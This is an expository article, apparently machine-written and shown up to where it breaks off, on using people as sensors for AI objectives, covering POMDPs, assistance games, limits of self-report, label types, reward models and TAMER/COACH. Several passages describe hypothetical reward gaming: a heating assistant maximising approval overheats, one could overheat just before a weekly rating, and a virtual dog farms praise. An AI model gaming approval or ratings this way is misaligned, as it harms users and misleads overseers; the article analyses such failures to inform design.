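# Using people as sensors for AI objectives: labels, targets and what goes wrong

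## What it means to use a person as a sensor

Automated systems often have objectives that depend on facts they cannot measure. A heating controller may have to keep somebody comfortable, but no instrument measures comfort directly. A support program may need to check whether a caller's phone has a signal again, but the phone is in the caller's hand. One solution is to have a person supply the missing fact. For *Humans-as-a-sensor for buildings*, Jayathissa, Quintana and colleagues (2020) gave smartwatches to 30 people on a Singapore campus and in two weeks collected 4,378 answers about whether the wearers wanted their surroundings warmer or cooler, brighter or dimmer, or quieter. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also use people as sensors whenever they ask a user what she wants or whether the last fix worked.

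A hidden state is a fact that matters to the objective but that the system cannot observe directly. A channel is any route by which information about a hidden state reaches the system, and a report is anything a person deliberately tells the system.

Suppose a home heating assistant with a thermometer, a clock and control of the boiler has to keep one resident comfortable without wasting gas. Her comfort is the hidden state. She can press a button marked "too cold", which gives the assistant a label (a report about a state, an action or an outcome), or set the dial to 21 °C, which gives it a target (a value, goal or rule for the system to reach or keep). If she presses the button, the assistant still has to work out how much heat would help. It doesn't have to do this when she sets the dial, because it can check the temperature with the thermometer. But it may hold 21 °C perfectly all winter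 and never receive any sign of whether that temperature suits her.

### The heating problem as a POMDP

The assistant makes a sequence of decisions. The state is everything about the house and the resident that affects the outcome, including the air temperature and whether she is cold. An action is something the assistant can do, such as running the boiler for the next half hour. An observation is what the assistant receives after acting: a thermometer reading, a button press, or half an hour without a press. The reward is a number assigned to each state and action, here high when she is comfortable and lower for every unit of gas used. Because the reward depends on her comfort, which the assistant can't observe directly, it can only estimate the reward from its belief, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given the observations so far.

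The standard model with these parts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) also includes in its definition the probability of each next state after an action and the probability of each observation in each state. When the observation is a person's report, the observation probabilities are a report model, which somebody has to guess or estimate from data.

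Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the resident is cold at 0.2 and leaves the boiler off for half an hour. If she was cold she stays cold, and if she was comfortable there is a one-in-four chance that she has become cold. Before any report arrives, the forecast is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Now she presses "too cold". The report model has her pressing with probability 0.6 when she is cold and 0.05 when she is not, perhaps by accident. Being cold and pressing has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24; being comfortable and pressing has probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The new belief that she is cold is 0.24 out of 0.27, or about 0.89. In symbols:

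b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

Here b is the old belief, a is the action, o is the observation and s′ is a possible new state. The sum is the forecast (0.4 for "cold"), and the factor in front of it comes from the report model. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation (0.27) makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The assistant also learns from silence. With the same numbers, half an hour without a press lowers the probability that she is cold from 0.4 to 0.22. The accuracy of that inference depends on the report model. If the resident dislikes making a fuss and presses only one time in ten when she is cold, the probability after silence should be 0.39, and an assistant using the first model would be too confident that she isn't cold and would leave her cold.

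Designers of language-model agents now write their problems in the same form. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work in a customer database, the state includes the user's private instruction. The agent never sees this instruction and has to work from the visible dialogue and the results of its tool calls. *EAU* (2026) splits the state into a part that tools act on and a part that belongs to a simulated user. Tool calls have fixed results, but the user's replies are drawn at random.

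### Inner conditions, goals and outside facts

The heating assistant lacks information about the resident's comfort, which is an inner condition. It would also work better with information about how much discomfort she will accept to save on the gas bill, which is a matter of her goals or values, and about whether somebody has left the bedroom window open, which is an outside fact she can see.

For AI assistants, the relevant inner conditions include overload. In *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) describe Organizm, a planning assistant that one of them used for six months. A calendar connection provided the user's appointments, but it did not show that a day's plan was too ambitious or that a reminder caused anxiety. The user supplied that information by rejecting plans and complaining about reminders.

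*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft. The player's goal is to build a particular house, but the assistant cannot see the design, and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ designs are possible. The assistant watches what the player builds and joins in. In one episode it made the walls too tall, and when the player broke a single block, it removed the others at that height.

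*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an agent can use a person as a sensor for outside facts. The agent provides telephone support for a mobile network. It can look up the account, but only the caller, played by another language model, can check the status bar or switch off airplane mode, so the agent has to ask. On the same tasks, models from early 2025, long since superseded, succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to work through the caller than when they controlled every tool themselves. The gap roughly measures how much having a person in the measuring chain reduces success, at least for those models.

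A single system may need several kinds of fact. Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati (2017), in *How to be Helpful?*, made a robot that helps a person assemble a small table, and deliberately gave it almost no ability to perceive the progress of the work. The robot asks the builder when a step is finished, which is an outside fact, and learns from her objections whether she likes to have parts held for her, which is a preference.

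The distinction matters because it determines whether the answer can be checked independently. Software on the phone could check whether airplane mode is on without asking the caller, but only the resident has direct access to her feeling of cold. Goals are even harder to check, because a person who has never thought about the trade-off between warmth and money may be making up her mind as she answers, in which case she had no settled preference to report.

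### When the person knows the reward function

A hidden goal also changes the mathematics, because the goal determines what counts as success. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the usual formal treatment, now better known as an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. The person observes θ at the start, but the robot has only a prior probability distribution over it. Because the robot is rewarded for doing what she wants, it has a reason to find out what that is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a POMDP whose hidden state combines the state of the world with θ, and that the only information the robot needs from the past is its current belief about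 θ.

The game differs from an ordinary POMDP in that the person chooses her actions with the robot's learning in mind, rather than emitting signals with fixed probabilities as part of the environment. She can therefore benefit from doing something that would be slightly wasteful if she were alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. Working for herself, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot with no prior view of her preferences would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that understands what she is signalling makes 50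 of each, worth 50. Similarly, in the heating example, putting on a jumper may well be the quicker way to get warm, but pressing the button also gives the assistant information it can use tomorrow.

The plain game does not fit the heating problem exactly, because it assumes that both players see the whole state of the world and that θ never changes. The resident's attitude to her gas bill might count as a fixed θ, but her comfort is hidden and changes by the hour, so a realistic model has to track both.

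### The information limit

However the designer sets up the problem, the assistant's actions can reflect only what has reached it. Talebirad and colleagues make this precise. Write S for the user's state, A for the assistant's action, and H for the information history, meaning all observations so far together with the record of which channels were open. The assistant picks its action from the history, so the user's state can influence the action only by way of the history. A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

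I(S;A) ≤ I(S;H)

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The action cannot depend on the user's state more than the history does.

Suppose the resident is equally likely to be cold or comfortable, so that learning which gives one bit of information, and suppose that a single report is right 85% of the time. (The 85% figure comes from the Tiger problem, a textbook POMDP in Lauri and colleagues' survey, where an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger.) That report carries about 0.39 of a bit. If the assistant has no other information about whether she is cold, its choice of boiler setting can't carry more than 0.39 of a bit about it, whatever software makes the choice.

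A better model can still help. It may know that people who have just come in from the snow tend to feel cold, and so get more out of a door sensor and a weather feed that were in the history all along. In that way it moves the action closer to the ceiling. It adds no facts about this particular resident to the history, so the ceiling stays where it was; raising it takes another report or another channel. (The argument holds the model's parameters fixed. If a company retrains the model on her past votes, those votes are user-specific information that came in through a channel of their own.)

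The inequality implies less than it may seem to, because mutual information is not the same as usefulness. If a controller's wires are crossed, so that it cools the house whenever the resident is cold and heats it whenever she is hot, its actions track her state perfectly, but she would be better off without it. Predictions can also be accurate without carrying any information. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who wanted no change in 225 of 231 votes. A program that always predicts "no change" for that person carries no information about the votes and is right 97% of the time, but it misses all six times when the person would have welcomed help.

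The inequality is also only an upper bound. It cannot show that a particular assistant performs badly because it lacks information, since the assistant may be making poor use of what it has. To find out, Talebirad and colleagues propose keeping the model fixed and testing it with no personal context, a static profile, recent written logs, calendar traces, and a combination of these. Their evidence so far comes from a single user, who is also an author, so the theorem is better supported than any claim about how much real assistants would gain from wider channels.

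### Inferring and measuring instead of asking

A designer who would rather not bother the resident can get information into the history in two other ways. The assistant can watch what she does and infer the rest, or the designer can give the assistant more instruments.

Inference from behaviour can work well. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant cut a simulated builder's own actions from about 200 to 158 per house, on houses that were not in its training data. But houses have a lot of regular structure, and behaviour often fits more than one goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove that this limits what an observer can conclude. In their example, a person is building one of two shapes from blocks. For the shape she wants, placing the next block at the side is the only good move; for the other shape, the side and the top are equally good. If the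 robot starts with a probability of 0.25 on the right shape and sees her place a block at the side, its belief can rise only to 0.4, even if it assumes that she never makes a mistake. It then finishes the wrong shape, whatever she does with her blocks. The paper's remedy is for the person to choose moves for what they convey and for the robot to read them that way, which makes her behaviour close to a report.

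Comfort is also hard to measure with instruments. Hirsch and colleagues followed 72 people for four weeks with smartwatches, sensor rings and air sensors at home and at work. Room temperature had a correlation of 0.45 with whether people wanted to be warmer or cooler, while heart rate had almost no correlation (0.024). They also cite an analysis of a large comfort database in which the Predicted Mean Vote, the building industry's standard formula, was right about an individual's sensation only 33% of the time. Its inventor designed it for groups. Jayathissa and colleagues' best model of thermal preference left out the room sensors and relied on body measurements, the person's earlier votes and earlier votes in the same room.

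Accuracy figures in this field can mislead because most people want no change most of the time, so a program can score well by always guessing that. Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, trained a separate predictor for each of 14 people on wearable and weather data, with accuracies from 0.39 to 0.93. After adjusting for how common each answer was, the predictor that reached 0.93 agreed with its wearer's votes no better than chance. The 64% that Jayathissa and colleagues report for thermal preference comes from a measure with the same weakness. When Hirsch and colleagues switched to a score that gives rare and common answers equal weight, only models trained on the person's own votes clearly beat the simple baselines, and their median score on the new data was still just 0.41 out of 1.

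So the instruments do not remove the need to ask people questions. Every one of these predictors learned from people's votes. Hirsch and colleagues say that predictions usually need 60 to 200 votes per person to stabilise, but their own data showed no clear stabilisation. No instrument measures goals, such as the resident's view of her gas bill. Asking directly also takes little effort by comparison. A full set of questions on the Singapore watches took less than 15 seconds, and the person answering had already taken account of her clothes, the draught and her lunch, so the designer did not have to measure them.

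## Choosing a quantity the person can actually report

A person can answer a question on a watch in a few seconds, but the answer is useful only if she is able to give it accurately. Before choosing a question, a designer can check whether the person has access to the quantity, whether she can express it in the form the question requires, and whether the system's model includes a variable that the answer bears on. The resident can't observe her boiler's efficiency. She can feel the cold, but she probably can't express it as a number of degrees. If she reports that the bedroom is stuffy, her meaning is clear, but an assistant that models only temperature, gas and whether she is cold can't use the report because it has no variable for stuffiness.

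### Sensations, reasons and memories

The best-known evidence against self-report concerns people's explanations of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had influenced them when the interviewers suggested it.

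Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people who are asked for a cause judge which one sounds plausible, rather than consulting a memory of what happened in their heads. Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, tested this with a job application in which they varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then estimated how much each detail had affected each rating. A second group, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect a reader. For intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, the readers' estimates correlated at 0.94 with the measured effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For liking, the readers' correlation was −0.31. Asking for causes is therefore of little use to a designer who wants information about one particular person,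 since even the readers' accurate answers added nothing that a stranger couldn't have supplied.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that other features may have mattered more to them. Critics who reanalysed the job-application data concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson's argument also doesn't apply to the most useful questions, because they accept that people know their current sensations, and know their emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. People can therefore report whether they are cold, but when asked what is making them cold, they may only be able to give a reasonable guess.

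People also lose access to what they felt as time passes. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. According to *The problem with retrospective reports* (2011), patients moved a marker on a screen every 60 seconds to show how much pain they felt, then judged the pain from memory within an hour of the procedure. Their judgements of total pain reflected how much it hurt at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013) reports that their length did not predict how patients felt about them afterwards.

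People will even act on such memories. In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers put a hand in painfully cold water twice, once for 60 seconds and once for 90, with the water slightly less cold for the last 30 seconds of the longer trial. Nearly 70% chose to repeat the longer trial. The same paper describes earlier work on film clips, in which a weighted average of the worst moment and the final one predicted people's overall ratings well, and including the clip's length did not improve the prediction.

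*Combining Experiences Over Time* confirmed that duration hardly affects how people rate pain afterward when the pain stays roughly constant, but found that it does when the intensity changes. Giving continuous ratings during the experience also altered the rating people gave at the end. A designer who asks the resident about her comfort every half hour may therefore change her answer to a question about the whole day.

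### Preferences that form during the answer

A resident might well make up her mind about the gas bill as she answers. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent. The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in the early 1970s. For example, one bet might offer a 90% chance of winning £10 and another a 10% chance of winning £90, so both are worth £9 on average. Many people who choose the safer bet still demand a higher price for giving up the riskier one. The two answers should agree if they came from one stored preference, but people focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price and on the chance of winning when they choose.

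In the MIT lecture *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, Schilbach (2020) pairs Nisbett and Wilson's results with work by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) on what they called coherent arbitrariness. Participants first considered whether they would buy an item at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. People with higher digits offered more, so the level of the offers was arbitrary. But the ordering was sensible, since nearly all participants offered more for the better of two wines, whatever their digits.

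People can also lose track of a choice they have just made. Johansson (2006), in *Choice Blindness*, secretly switched the product people had picked for its taste or smell, and they detected no more than a third of the switches.

Slovic's claim was about what often happens, and it is easy to overgeneralize. Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, replied in 2008 that people also have inherent preferences, which may lie dormant until they try something. Someone who can't say how firm she likes a pillow may know after a few nights on one, and if it gives her a stiff neck, she didn't construct that discomfort when asked about it. Familiar sensations are probably the safest thing to ask people about. The participant in Hirsch and colleagues' study who almost always voted for no change was at least consistent, although a habit of pressing the same button would produce the same data.

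I don't expect theory to settle which preferences are stable, but a designer can easily check a particular one by asking for it in two forms and on different days. If the person's choices and the prices they state imply the same trade-off each time, there is some reason to treat the answers as measurements. If the answers conflict, averaging them won't recover a true value, because there may not be one.

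### When the answer has nothing to attach to

Even when a person knows what she wants and says it clearly, an assistant may be unable to use what she says. John Wentworth's Alignment Forum post *The Pointers Problem* gives this problem its name. People's values are about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear and which are therefore latent variables in their models of the world. Wentworth treats the person as an agent who picks the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for the latent variables in her model. To help her, an assistant has to optimise u, but its model has different variables, Y, and u is not defined on Y without a translation between the two sets of variables.

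Sometimes what a person values can't be translated into the assistant's model of the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but nothing in the world corresponds to their happiness. An assistant that adopts her model also adopts her mistakes, but its own model may not include what she cares about.

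The stuffy bedroom is a mild case, and the belief update from the heating problem shows what goes wrong. A report changes the belief only if its probability differs between the possible states. If every state in the model is a combination of temperature, gas use and whether she is cold, and stuffiness is unrelated to all three, then "stuffy" is equally probable in every state. That probability cancels when the assistant divides by the overall probability of the report, so the belief stays the same. A designer might record "stuffy" as "too hot" so that the answer has some effect, but the assistant would then turn the boiler down and make the room cold as well as stuffy.

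The better fix is to add a variable for stuffiness to the model, along with a carbon dioxide or humidity sensor to help estimate it. This should work because "stuffiness" refers to a real pattern. Wentworth makes the same point about trees. Examining one tree helps you predict what the next will be like, so even an observer with a very different model could discover the category. Adding a variable would not work if she wanted the radiators on to keep out harmful "night air", which people once believed in.

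Abram Demski, from whose posts Wentworth took the name, objected in the comments to looking for a general rule of translation. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about what should happen then. Demski would have the system learn those views, along with the beliefs a person would endorse on reflection, because a system that has her values exactly right can still make plans she distrusts if it acts on beliefs she distrusts. This seems right as far as it goes, but the reports would then also have to cover what she would endorse. In the heating case, she could be asked whether she would still want the radiators on if the night air turned out to be harmless.

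### Approval and reflective benefit

An answer can pass all three checks and still measure the wrong thing. Talebirad and colleagues distinguish R, a user's immediate evaluation of an action, from U, her reflective assessment, at a specified later time, of whether the action was beneficial. The assistant usually receives R while it is working, but U may arrive much later, when the consequences have appeared, or not at all.

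Suppose the assistant can heat the living room by x degrees above the usual 19 °C, and the resident's approval that evening is R = 4x − x²/2. When the gas bill comes, she subtracts three points for each extra degree, so her later judgement is U = R − 3x = x − x²/2. Both rise over the first degree, R from 0 to 3.5 and U from 0 to 0.5. Beyond that, U falls while R keeps rising until it peaks at x = 4. An assistant that maximises approval therefore adds four degrees, which gives R = 8 and U = −4. She later judges this to be worse than no extra heat, for which U = 0.

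This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, takes a strong version of the law, in which an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimise. The heating example supports a weaker version, because approval would be a good guide if the assistant could add no more than one degree. The damage depends on how far the assistant's available actions reach beyond the range in which the two quantities agree, so a more capable assistant with the same rating button can do worse.

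In one hospital trial, patients' ratings did not match the experience they were supposed to summarise. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned half of 682 patients to have a short, milder interval added at the end of the procedure. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant, rating it 4.4 where the others gave 4.9, although it had lasted longer. The added interval may still have been good for them. The researchers hoped that better memories would bring patients back for later examinations, and a few more uncomfortable minutes would have been worth it for a patient whose cancer a doctor caught that way.

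The later judgement can be wrong too. It can take account of the gas bill, which the resident couldn't see that evening, but it relies on memory, with the distortions that Redelmeier and Kahneman found. A designer can reduce the problem by using reports made at the time for how things felt and later reports for whether the result was worth its price.

### Which missing facts are worth asking for

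In software work, the designer can check independently whether an answer helped by running the finished program's tests. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, used such tests to find out which missing information mattered most. They took 500 bug reports and other requests from open-source projects, had OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrite them to leave out particular kinds of information, and gave 700 of the rewritten versions to a coding agent. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% on the full requests to 23.7% on the rewritten ones.

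To estimate how much each kind of information mattered, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained models to predict success from the kinds of information present. They then computed Shapley values, which average the difference each input makes across combinations of the others. Information about the error itself, such as the message or the place where the program crashed, scored 0.183. Details of how to implement the fix scored 0.098, and a description of the expected behaviour scored 0.057. As they say, the order is only suggestive because the confidence intervals overlap.

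They also argue that the information users most often leave out is not the information that matters most, but their figures conflict. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of underspecified requests and error information from 33%, while in the table these figures are swapped. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most valuable, and much of the mismatch disappears.

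Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the answer was missing from the shortened request but present in the original. "Which Python version?" tended to pass, while "What is the optimal version?" tended to fail. A user could share an error trace but not the order in which internal components ran. Answerable questions typically asked for something the user could see, copy or do, and for a precise value or a small example rather than a general description. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable.

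The researchers then trained a much smaller model to ask answerable questions about valuable information. The agent solved 36.8% of 250 test requests with this model's questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's and 22.4% with none, and the small model asked fewer questions than GPT-5. When the researchers removed the reward for answerability, success dropped to 24.4%, which they attributed to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's context. That explanation looks incomplete, because the share of answerable questions had fallen only from 37% to 34%, and the agent solved 29.6% of requests with questions from a small version of GPT-5, of which 34% were also answerable.

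GPT-5 stood in for real users. It had the full request, so it never forgot anything, but it couldn't run a command to find out something new. "Answerable" here means that somebody had once written the answer down. This is a reasonable proxy for whether a user has access to the answer, but it can overestimate access when the user has forgotten the answer and underestimate it when the user could find it out.

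### Three questions for the heating assistant

"Are you cold now?" does well on all these criteria. The resident can feel the answer and give it with one press. The assistant's model already includes "cold" as a hidden state, with a report model to interpret the press. But being cold is not quite the same as wanting more heat. Someone under a thick duvet may notice the cold air and enjoy it. If the assistant is deciding whether to run the boiler, "Would you like it warmer?" is closer to the decision. The Singapore watches collected preferences in this way.

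Answering "Were you comfortable this week?" relies on memory. Suppose a resident would have rated her discomfort at 5 out of 10 every evening from Monday to Saturday and at 1 on Sunday, for a total of 31. In another week, she would have rated it at 1 every evening until the boiler failed on Sunday, when she would have rated it at 7, for a total of 13. If she remembers a week as the average of its worst evening and its last, she scores the first week 3 and the second 7, and reports that the second was worse even though it was much better. The experiments behind this rule covered minutes, not weeks, so these numbers are only an illustration. An assistant rewarded for her answer could earn a higher reward by overheating the house on Sunday evening, just before asking. A single "no" also doesn't show which of the week's 336 half-hourly boiler decisions were wrong. The designer would do better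 to ask how comfortable she is at a few scattered moments and have the software combine her answers.

"How much do you value comfort against cost?" is the hardest question to answer and the one the assistant most needs answered. The reward function requires an exchange rate between degrees and pounds, and even if she has a settled view, "seven out of ten" doesn't convert into one. People who weigh such factors for a living aren't especially good at stating the weights. Nisbett and Wilson cite a review of studies, mostly of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, which found serious discrepancies between the weights they reported and the weights implied by their judgements, though usually some correspondence too.

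A concrete offer is easier to answer and to use. The assistant could ask whether she would pay £12 a month more to have the evenings one degree warmer. If she accepts at £12 and refuses at £20, the extra degree is worth between £12 and £20 a month to her, and the assistant can put that range directly into its reward function. The opening price may pull her answer towards it, as the social security digits did, so the designer should vary it. It would also be sensible to ask again after the first winter bill, when she has felt the extra warmth and paid for it.

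## Collecting labels and learning an objective from them

A price question establishes only how many pounds a month a degree of warmth is worth to the resident. The assistant also has to score evenings it has never discussed with her, such as one with a chilly start followed by a warm supper. She can't judge every possible evening in advance, so designers usually collect labels on a few and fit a function, called the reward model, that predicts how she would judge the rest. They then train the assistant to score well on the reward model. How well this works depends on the form of the labels and on what the designers assume about how people produce them.

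### Five forms of label

| Label | Heating example | What it conveys | What it costs the resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| State label | "I am cold" | Her condition now, but not what the assistant should have done | One press while she feels it |
| Numerical rating | "This evening was 6 out of 10" | How good the evening was, on her own scale | Little time, but she has to keep the scale steady for months |
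| Pairwise comparison | "Tuesday was better than Monday" | Which was better, but not whether either was good | Remembering or reviewing two evenings |
| Correction | "You should have started the boiler at five" | A better action | Knowing what would have worked |
| Judgement of success | "Yes, the bedroom was warm by bedtime" | Whether the assistant did the job | One answer at the end, if she can see the result |

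A rating needs a reference point, so it can be less informative than its numerical form suggests. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that rating one thing at a time puts a heavy burden on the person to stay consistent. If the resident's 6 in October would have been a 5 in January, the reward model can't detect the shift. In a comparison, each option is the reference point for the other, provided that the two are comparable. Many interfaces let people answer "equal" or "can't compare". Designers commonly treat "equal" as an even chance of either choice and discard the pairs that people can't compare. For the heating assistant, discarding those pairs could remove the hardest trade-offs between warmth and money, which it most needs to learn.

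The designer must also choose how much behaviour each label covers. A resident who labels a whole evening has plenty of context, but her label, like the question about her week, doesn't single out any boiler decision. Labels on single decisions are easier to learn from but tedious to give. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a compromise in which the person labels single steps but sees several from the same episode together.

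Corrections can carry more information than ratings, but they require the person giving them to know more. Knox and Stone (2009) observe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that a trainer sometimes knows that an agent has done badly without knowing why. The resident knows that the bedroom was cold at ten, but she may not know when the boiler should have started.

People don't always use labels as the designer intended. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave people a way to reward a simulated robot for what it had just done, and found that they also used it to encourage what they hoped the robot would do next. This is a sensible way to teach, but a program that credits such a reward to the previous action will reinforce something the person didn't mean to reward.

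### From labels to a reward model to a policy

Suppose the designer settles on comparisons. The assistant runs the heating for two weeks and records each evening's temperatures, boiler settings and gas use. The software picks pairs of evenings for the resident to compare, preferably pairs where her answer could change its decisions. The designer then fits a reward model that reproduces her choices as closely as possible.

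Next, a learning algorithm tries boiler schedules, either in simulation or in the house itself. It adjusts the policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) towards schedules that the reward model scores highly. The new policy produces evenings unlike the earlier ones. The resident compares some of these, and the cycle repeats.

Kaufmann and colleagues explain that splitting the work this way has practical advantages. Fitting the reward model is an ordinary prediction problem, so the designer can test it on choices left out of the fitting. The assistant can also practise on thousands of evenings that nobody labelled, because the reward model scores them.

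The reward model can fail because the designer fits it to the resident's choices between evenings she has lived through, then uses it to search among evenings she hasn't. If every evening she compared was between 17 and 21 °C and she usually chose the warmer one, the model may well give its highest score to 27 °C. Testing it on more choices from the same range wouldn't reveal the error. She has to judge some of the evenings the new policy produces, so the cycle needs to repeat.

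### The Boltzmann choice rule

To fit a reward model to comparisons, the designer needs a report model for them. Assuming that the resident always picks the better evening would be too strict, since a single slip could rule out the truth. The usual assumption is that she errs more often when the two are close:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β(G(a) − G(b)))

Here a and b are two courses of events, such as two evenings, and G(a) and G(b) are their returns, meaning the total reward over each evening. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably she picks the one with the higher return. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very large β she almost never errs. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts β(G(a) − G(b)) into the probability that she picks a, with σ(0) = 0.5. This is the Boltzmann choice rule, which for two options is the same as the Bradley–Terry model in statistics.

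Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices she actually made as probable as possible. Each answer pushes up the return of the option she chose relative to the other, with a strength of β(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave to her choice. With β = 1, the strength is 0.27 for an answer the model gave a probability of 0.73, and 0.73 for a surprising answer it gave a probability of 0.27.

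Adding ten points to every evening's return leaves the differences in the formula unchanged, so no number of comparisons can show whether both evenings were miserable. Doubling every return while halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't distinguish strong preferences reported carelessly from weak preferences reported with care. If the designer needs to know whether she was comfortable at all, he has to collect a state label as well.

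Now suppose the assistant is considering two hypotheses. If the resident puts warmth first, a warm and expensive Tuesday has a return one point higher than a cool and cheap Monday. If she puts thrift first, the difference is minus one. The assistant starts at 50% on each, with β = 1, and she says that she preferred Tuesday. That answer has probability σ(1) = 0.73 if she puts warmth first and σ(−1) = 0.27 if she puts thrift first, so the belief in "warmth first" rises to

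0.5 × 0.73 ÷ (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

Each further independent answer of this kind multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. After three agreeing answers the odds are about 20 to 1, and the belief is 95%.

### When several answers share one error

The rise from 73% to 95% depends on the three answers being independent. Suppose the resident gives all three on one evening, just after walking home through snow. If her second and third answers repeat the judgement behind her first, the belief should stay at 73%.

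A mixture of the two cases is more realistic. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the three answers repeat one judgement and a 10% chance that they are independent. Three votes for the warm evening then have probability 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.73³, or about 0.70, if she puts warmth first, and 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.27³, or about 0.24, if she puts thrift first. The two extra answers should therefore raise the belief by one percentage point, to 74%. Even with a 50% chance of repetition, the belief should reach no more than 80%. An assistant that assumes independence would reach 95% whatever the chance of repetition.

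The same arithmetic applies to three raters who studied the same guidelines or who are all biased toward long answers. The problem is worse if the shared bias is unrelated to what they are judging. If the snow would have made the resident choose the warm evening regardless of her values, her three answers carry no information about those values.

A designer can find out how much error the answers share by repeating some questions on the same day and others a week later. If answers from the same day agree noticeably more often, they probably share a temporary influence, and the software should give them less weight. This check won't detect a bias that lasts for months.

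### TAMER, COACH and the meaning of a rating

Early systems often treated a person's ratings as reward for the agent to accumulate. This can go wrong when the agent finds a way to collect praise repeatedly. For example, a virtual dog that earns praise for each step towards its bed, but no equal penalty for stepping away, can accumulate reward by walking back and forth.

Knox and Stone's 2009 answer was TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They treated each signal as the person's judgment of an action, with its consequences already taken into account. A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's signal for action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future signals. People take a moment to react, so in a fast driving task the program spread each signal over the agent's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds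 earlier.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for good and another for bad. These labels sped up early learning, but the agents' eventual skill was limited by what their trainers could tell them. After two practice runs, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game, while an earlier program that learned without a trainer had taken about 120 games to reach 50 lines. But programs that practised for thousands of games eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, and most of the trainers stopped after five games because they thought they couldn't improve the agent any further.

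TAMER predicts a rating from the state and the action alone. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that people's ratings also depend on how the agent has been behaving. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares, using a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route. People who had watched a bad dog gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had watched a passable dog and −10.8 from those who had watched a good one.

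Their algorithm, COACH, therefore reads a rating as an estimate of the advantage:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

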